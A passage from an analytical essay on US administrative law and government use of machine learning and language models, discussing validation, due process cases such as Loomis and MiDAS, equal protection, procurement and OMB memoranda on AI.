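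She also needs facts that the table leaves out. If the 3,400 avoided errors were mostly undeserved payments, the system saves public money while refusing more people who qualify. If they were mostly wrongful denials of other claimants, far more people gain than lose. She also needs the rate of wrongful denial for everyone else to tell whether the group's increase from 5 to 7 percent opens a gap or closes one. Beyond the two options in the table, the agency could test a system retrained with a penalty for wrongful denials, or one that approves claims but sends every proposed refusal to an official.

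An agency can also use the example to estimate how many cases to reserve, a question that Engstrom and Ho leave open. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 12 to 9 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the agency would need to check about 1,600 decisions by officials and as many by the machine. To have the same chance of detecting the rise from 5 to 7 percent in the group, it would need to check about 2,200 of the group's claims decided by officials and as many decided by the machine. Since the group makes up a fifth of claimants, a simple random reserve would need about 11,000 claims. An agency that reserved just enough claims to confirm the overall improvement would probably miss the harm to the group, unless it reserved extra claims from the group.

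Coglianese could hardly have supplied one set of weights to suit mail sorting, pilots' licences and disability benefits. But if an agency doesn't choose its weights until the results are in, an administrator who already wants the system can then decide that accuracy matters most. That would be harder to do if the agency had published its priorities before the trial, including the largest increase in wrongful denials it would accept for any group.

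### General-purpose language models

The preconditions suit the narrow systems that Coglianese had in mind. A general-purpose language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is already trained, and an official can give it a new task by describing the task in ordinary words. Two of the preconditions therefore seem not to apply, because she can ask for a "reasonable" answer without defining the word and doesn't need a file of past cases.

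Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a safeguard is lost when general-purpose models replace narrow systems. To build a narrow system, a team has to define a right answer, collect labelled examples and count the errors. A team that uses a general-purpose model can skip all of these steps, so checking whether it works becomes optional.

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (2026), Coglianese describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to review contracts at the Veterans Administration. Staff asked the model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The model apparently selected contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would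 never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Coglianese uses the episode to warn against trusting confident answers, but DOGE could also have applied his 2020 framework, because sorting contracts is a repeated task. Hospital managers could have judged a random sample of the contracts, and DOGE could have counted the model's mistakes before acting on its list.

If a general-purpose model has to choose one of a fixed set of injury codes, an agency can measure its errors exactly as it would for a narrow system. The researchers in Dane County likewise scored Llama 3 by the same measure as the judge. Relins and Birks therefore go too far when they say that accuracy can't be quantified for general-purpose models, though their objection is much stronger for open-ended writing. A summary of a case file can be correct in every sentence and still mislead by leaving something out, or can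 describe one ethnic group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour. Relins and Birks also point out that an official can often verify such a summary only by reading the whole file, which uses up the time that the model saved. That is a good argument against relying on officials to check everything, but an agency can still validate the model by having experts read a random sample of files in full and estimate how often the summaries mislead.

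An agency cannot check a tool's answers against a sample when it makes a decision only once. Coglianese asked ChatGPT where the Environmental Protection Agency should set its limit for ozone, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The agency sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so there is no record of similar answers to check. Coglianese concludes that officials would have to analyse the consequences of the alternatives, much as they do now. His 2020 preconditions would also have ruled out machine learning for this task because there is too little data.

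Drafting regulations falls somewhere between the contracts and the ozone limit. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that officials apparently believed it could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department could have lawyers grade drafts without knowing who or what wrote them, and count the hours needed to correct each one. This would show whether Gemini drafts well, but not whether the regulation is a good idea. Experts who draft a rule themselves also often work out the policy as they write.

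An agency's test results may also apply to only one version of a model. Coglianese advised agencies to check every upgrade, assuming that they would know about it and could wait for the results, but a company that runs its model over the internet may change it on its own schedule. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a record of each system's purpose, evaluations and versions, and that some updates count legally as changes to the rule the system applies. Those updates would require a new public process. The proposal would give the check legal force, but only if the agency's contract lets it find out when the model changes.

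An agency also can't validate a general-purpose model once and for all. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argue that such models do so many things that even performance standards, normally a flexible way to regulate, are unlikely to work well. They are writing about government's regulation of AI, but an agency that buys a model has a similar difficulty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) presents an overview for Dutch government that rates more than 30 models on criteria including cost, energy use, bias and factuality. This overview is a multi-factor table much like the one Coglianese recommends, and it is useful for choosing among models. But it doesn't compare them with human officials or cover an agency's particular task, so it isn't enough for deciding whether the agency should use any of them.

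Coglianese also assumed that an agency would make a distinct decision to use machine learning, because a narrow system takes money and months to build. A new use of a language model takes about as much work as writing a prompt, and Relins and Birks note that police staff often start using the models on their own initiative. The stakes can also change without anyone noticing, as when a supervisor relies on a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child needs protection. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop operational use of general-purpose models until better evidence exists, and that public services prefer a narrow tool wherever one is feasible and record their reasons when they choose otherwise. The second recommendation would fit easily into Coglianese's framework as a third column in the table.

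## What holds an agency accountable once it uses machine learning?

In Part III of his report, Coglianese concludes that nothing in American administrative or constitutional law bars agencies from using machine learning as such. He considers delegation, due process, transparency, privacy and equal protection, and thinks a carefully designed system can satisfy all of them. An agency can still break the law with a particular system. In his Harvard seminar, Coglianese said he had agency lawyers in mind, who tend to resist change, and they may well need to hear that the law doesn't forbid the technology. But a person whose benefits have stopped needs to know how to find out why and how to get a mistake corrected.

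### Delegation and privacy

Congress may let an agency make rules only if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese points out that no machine learning system could work from a principle that vague, because someone has to state its goal mathematically, in an objective function. His point doesn't quite address the requirement, because the principle has to come from Congress, whereas the agency or its contractor writes the objective function. A precise formula can't make up for a statute that gives no guidance. His conclusion that agencies may use machine learning still holds, because a government body with authority to decide something can generally use a machine to do it, as Los Angeles does in timing its traffic lights.

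A related doctrine stops Congress from handing government decisions to private parties. Coglianese thinks it doesn't apply to algorithms, because the concern is that private parties may serve their own interests, and an algorithm has none. But the firm that builds the algorithm does have its own interests. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company estimates how much money is needed, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission decides. By the same reasoning, an agency could rely on a contractor's model if the agency keeps real control of the result.

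In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the law professors Ryan Calo and Citron doubt that agencies keep control. They argue that Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can adapt to new conditions, and that officials who can't explain or change their own software have given up both advantages. Their argument is about whether agencies deserve their power, and a court couldn't easily turn it into a rule.

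In another recent decision, SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court found a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, as the law blog Notice & Comment explains. Where that right applies, an agency can't impose the penalty itself, whether or not it uses an algorithm.

On privacy, Coglianese notes that agencies already handle medical histories and Social Security numbers under the Privacy Act of 1974 and the E-Government Act of 2002. The one danger he sees as peculiar to machine learning is that a model can combine harmless-looking data to predict something a person has kept private, such as her sexual orientation or politics. He answers that courts would strike down malicious uses and that differential privacy removes the danger. This technique adds random noise to results so that including or leaving out any one person's record hardly changes them,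 which makes it hard for an outsider to work out what her record contains. But it doesn't stop an agency from learning a pattern from other people's data and using it to predict something private about her. An agency might also do this for a respectable purpose, such as finding fraud, in which case a court would not find malice.

### Reasons for a system and reasons for a decision

Coglianese distinguishes "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government holds and does, from "reasoned transparency", which means giving adequate reasons for a decision. Fishbowl transparency has many legal exceptions, including ones that let an agency withhold trade secrets and some details of law enforcement.

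Giving reasons is harder, because a model's output doesn't show that one thing caused another. Coglianese thinks an agency can satisfy the courts by describing the type of algorithm, its objective and the data it processes, and by showing that it has validated the system. He compares the system to a thermometer. An official who penalises a food-processing company for storing perishable food too warm must know that her thermometer is accurate, but she needn't understand how it works.

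Coglianese expects judges to defer to agencies on technical matters, as they long have. Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it didn't end deference on questions of fact. If a model determines eligibility, a court could accept the agency's evidence that the model predicts well and still decide for itself whether what the model predicts is what the statute means by "disabled".

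Coglianese's main authority is State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. The state's supreme court rejected his due process claim, holding that he could check the personal information used in the score and had no right to know everything about its design. In the seminar, Coglianese cited the case as showing that even a black-box algorithm can provide the explanations due process requires. The case shows less than that, since by his own account COMPAS isn't machine learning, and it was opaque because a company kept it secret, not because nobody could understand it. The court also stressed that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge. An agency can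 cite Loomis to defend a score that officials weigh with other evidence, but hardly one that decides the case.

The thermometer analogy has a weakness too. A thermometer measures the food in a particular store, whereas many models estimate something about a person from what happened to other people with similar records. Huq illustrates the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can be fairly confident that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past can look at it. If both conclude that it is blue and are wrong, the owner was just unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight. A thermometer is like the friend, and so, more or less, is a model that reads a miner's own chest X-ray. A fraud model that works from a claimant's general profile is like the owner.

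Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistical evidence for predictions, such as whether someone will return to court. He is more hesitant when the state is blaming someone for a past act, because people have less reason to behave well if the finding doesn't depend on what they did. He then discounts this problem, arguing that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. That seems too quick, because a person accused of fraud has her own interest in a finding about what she did.

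Even an excellent validation result may say little about her. Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 3 percent of the honest ones. It is right about nearly 97 percent of claimants. But it flags 1,800 fraudsters and 2,940 honest people, so the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

1,800 / (1,800 + 2,940) ≈ 38%

An agency could truthfully tell a court that its system is 97 percent accurate even if most of the people the system flags are flagged wrongly. Those errors would be tolerable if a flag only prompted an investigation, but the agency could not defend treating a flag as its final decision.

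From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency treated flags from a system called MiDAS as findings of fraud. MiDAS averaged a claimant's earnings over each quarter and flagged weeks in which she had reported none. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income, would appear to have earned $500 every week and to have lied about it. Using MiDAS, the state accused at least 34,000 people of fraud in two years and took money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed its fraud cases and reversed 64 percent of them. Calo and Citron also cite higher estimates of the error rate, from 85 percent to more than 90 percent. Because MiDAS applied fixed rules, the agency could have told each claimant exactly how it reached its result. Many would have seen the mistake at once from that explanation, but not from a general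 assurance about the system's design.

Calo and Citron describe other failures that reached the courts. Houston's school district used secret scores, based on pupils' test results, to decide which teachers to dismiss. A federal court sided with the teachers on due process in 2017 because they had no way to replicate and challenge their scores. In Idaho, a budget formula cut home care for disabled people, and more than 18 percent of the records behind it were incomplete or unbelievable. The judge wanted regular testing and a proper appeals process, and held that the agency's notices were unlawful because they didn't explain the cuts. Neither court treated validation as a substitute for an explanation. Coglianese doesn't discuss either case in Part III.

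These cases don't refute Coglianese, however. Most of the systems used fixed formulas, and most belonged to states. Calo and Citron also acknowledge that those that end up in court are presumably among the worst. Houston had never verified its scores and Michigan hadn't checked its accusations, so both would have failed the tests Coglianese recommends.

Huq offers the better defence of Coglianese's position. He takes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Huq warns against concluding that everyone should have a right to such a review. Reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them, and the people who appeal will often be those with the most money or knowledge, not those with the best cases. Many benefit rules also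 admit only a fixed list of facts, so a claimant's further reasons couldn't change the result. If the system lacks a relevant fact, he would rather improve the system for everyone. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforced through audits. (A system is well calibrated if, among the people it rates 30 percent likely to do something, about 30 percent do.)

But one can accept Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision and still support a right to reasons. Explaining individual decisions also helps to find the faults that he wants agencies to repair. In Arkansas, nurses used to judge how much home care disabled people needed. When the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm, the people who later sued had their care cut by an average of 43 percent. The system recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. At the trial, the algorithm's author worked through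 the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand at a lawyer's request and found an error that nobody at the agency had noticed. Huq accepts that reviewing single cases may help to diagnose a faulty system. He also mentions software that approximates the reasons for a model's individual predictions, so an agency could often give a claimant more than the general description that Coglianese considers sufficient.

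Agencies that use language models no longer lack reasons to give for their decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would get fluent reasons specific to their cases. But a referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes, so she may be signing an argument she hasn't checked.

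Coglianese has moved closer to Huq since 2020. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he calls due process requirements "pragmatic" and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Elsewhere he concedes that an automated state might be smarter and more accountable but less empathic. EU law includes a right to a human decision, and Europe's experience gives some support to doubts about such a right. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that it has achieved none of its supporters' goals, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes finding other legal means of protecting human agency.

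### Discrimination that is easy to find and hard to prove

Coglianese expects few equal protection claims against machine learning to succeed. The Constitution forbids intentional discrimination, and a system trained to predict eligibility has a neutral goal. Even if race is among its variables, it is hard to tell how the model used it. Courts have objected when government consistently favours or disfavours a group, which he thinks an algorithm is unlikely to do. He adds that if a court applied its strictest standard, the agency could often show a compelling purpose.

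This forecast may be right, but it seems at odds with Coglianese's earlier argument that biased algorithms are easier to detect than biased people. Both can be true, because an auditor can show that a system wrongly refuses one group more often without proving that anyone intended it. A plaintiff could therefore have excellent evidence of harm and no constitutional claim. That gives agencies a reason not to worry about losing in court, but it doesn't make the system acceptable. It may also show that a law built around human motives misses much of the harm that software can do.

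The Loomis litigation gave an early example. COMPAS took account of sex in some way, and when the case reached the US Supreme Court, the federal government conceded that this raised "a serious constitutional question". It still advised the Court not to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS used the information, and the Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about how COMPAS should treat sex, and the state seems to have left that decision to the vendor.

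Coglianese also makes a legal mistake in footnote 319, where he writes that federal officials violate equal protection only if they discriminate intentionally, but that state officials can violate it without intent. The Supreme Court rejected the second claim in Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), which concerned a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court required proof of a discriminatory purpose under the Fourteenth Amendment, which governs states and their local governments. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion about federal agencies, but a state official who relied on the footnote would misunderstand what counts as a violation.

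Arlington Heights also makes intent somewhat easier to prove than Coglianese suggests. The Court allowed plaintiffs to use circumstantial evidence, such as the events leading up to a decision and departures from normal procedure. A plaintiff could look for intent in the emails of the people who chose the model's target and variables, without having to work out how the algorithm reaches its results. She would still lose if she could show only that they knew about the harm. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Court held that officials must have acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. An agency that finds a racial gap in its own tests can therefore keep the system to save money without violating this rule.

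The law on the open use of race has become stricter since the report. Coglianese relied partly on cases that let universities consider race as one factor among many. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court struck down two admissions programmes that did so. An agency can no longer rely much on the defence that race is only one of a model's many variables, even if it included race to correct a bias. Legislation or regulations could instead forbid unjustified harm to a group regardless of intent, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from enforcing such rules.

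### Who designs the system?

Coglianese advises agencies that hire a firm to build a system to secure, in the contract, the right to see and disclose enough about the algorithm, the data and the validation results. In the seminar he called the problem of trade secrets "easily fixable" if officials think of it in advance. The Houston court's ruling gives agencies a reason to negotiate for these rights. The court left the vendor's secrets intact but said that if a secret system denies due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy, so the agency bears the loss.

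Many agencies hadn't thought about accountability before they began using algorithms. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study that asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial details of its development. Most agencies didn't have the algorithm, and most had no record of what problem it was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

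Mulligan and Bamberger think better contract terms would solve only part of the problem. Someone has to choose what a system predicts, which data it learns from, and whether it should err towards wrongly paying people or wrongly refusing them. If officials made these choices in a regulation, they would usually have to explain them and invite public comment. When an agency buys a system, the vendor often makes them, and procurement law mainly covers price and fair competition. Benefits claimants can't challenge the contract, though losing bidders usually can. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want agencies to treat important design choices as policy, with expert analysis, a written record and public participation. They also propose "contestable design", which exposes the values built into a system and lets people keep questioning them while it is in use.

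Coglianese writes that affected people may need a chance to question the main design choices, and he regards public comment and hearings as a familiar procedure that agencies can adapt. In Arkansas, after the federal case, a state judge ordered the agency to stop using its care algorithm because it hadn't told the public, when it made the rule, that the algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. It is harder to decide how often to repeat the process. An agency can't hold a public consultation every time it retrains a model, but it could hold one when it changes what the model predicts, which groups it affects or the balance between kinds of error.

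### Advice from ACUS and rules from the White House

Coglianese said in 2021 that his report had contributed to ACUS's Statement #20, and ACUS has returned to the subject several times since. In 2022 it made recommendations on automated legal guidance, such as chatbots that answer tax questions, and in 2024 it made recommendations on algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement. In June 2023, ACUS adopted Recommendation 2023-3, which suggests that agencies use such tools to review existing regulations for outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references. Under the recommendation, staff should assess the output carefully before relying on it, and if it influences a new rule, the agency should explain how. ACUS deliberately left out the more ambitious task of identifying rules to strengthen or abolish, because the risks and benefits were still unclear. ACUS asks whether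 a tool would do the work "more efficiently, cost-effectively, and accurately", which implies a comparison with current practice, but it doesn't explain how to make one.

Agencies may ignore ACUS's recommendations, but they have to follow directives from the president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020, five days before Coglianese finished his report. The order set out principles for civilian agencies, including that the benefits of AI should significantly outweigh its risks, and required them to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI.

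In March 2024, OMB turned such principles into detailed requirements in memorandum M-24-10. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to assess the benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it in use. An agency that couldn't quantify the benefits was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which is close to Coglianese's comparison.

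M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before deployment, impact assessments, continuing monitoring and human oversight. People harmed by a decision should also be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

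OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test and monitor a system, provide some form of appeal, and state the benefits they expect, supported by measurements or other analysis. It doesn't require them to find out how often the officials who do the work now make mistakes, or to compare the system with those officials, so a system could pass every test and still be worse than the people it replaced. Enforcement is also largely internal, because a claimant can't ordinarily sue an agency for breaching the memorandum.

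In a companion memorandum, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies buying AI to settle who owns the data and other intellectual property, avoid dependence on one vendor, and secure the access they need to monitor a system. This is much like Coglianese's advice, though it doesn't provide the public process that Mulligan and Bamberger want. In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, which requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

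OMB's government-wide AI inventory for 2024, as first published that December, listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, and the agencies classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. Engstrom and colleagues had found 157 uses in 2019, but they were searching public sources from outside government, so part of the increase reflects better reporting. A citizen can learn from an inventory that a system exists and what it is for, but not whether it makes more mistakes than the officials who used to do the work.
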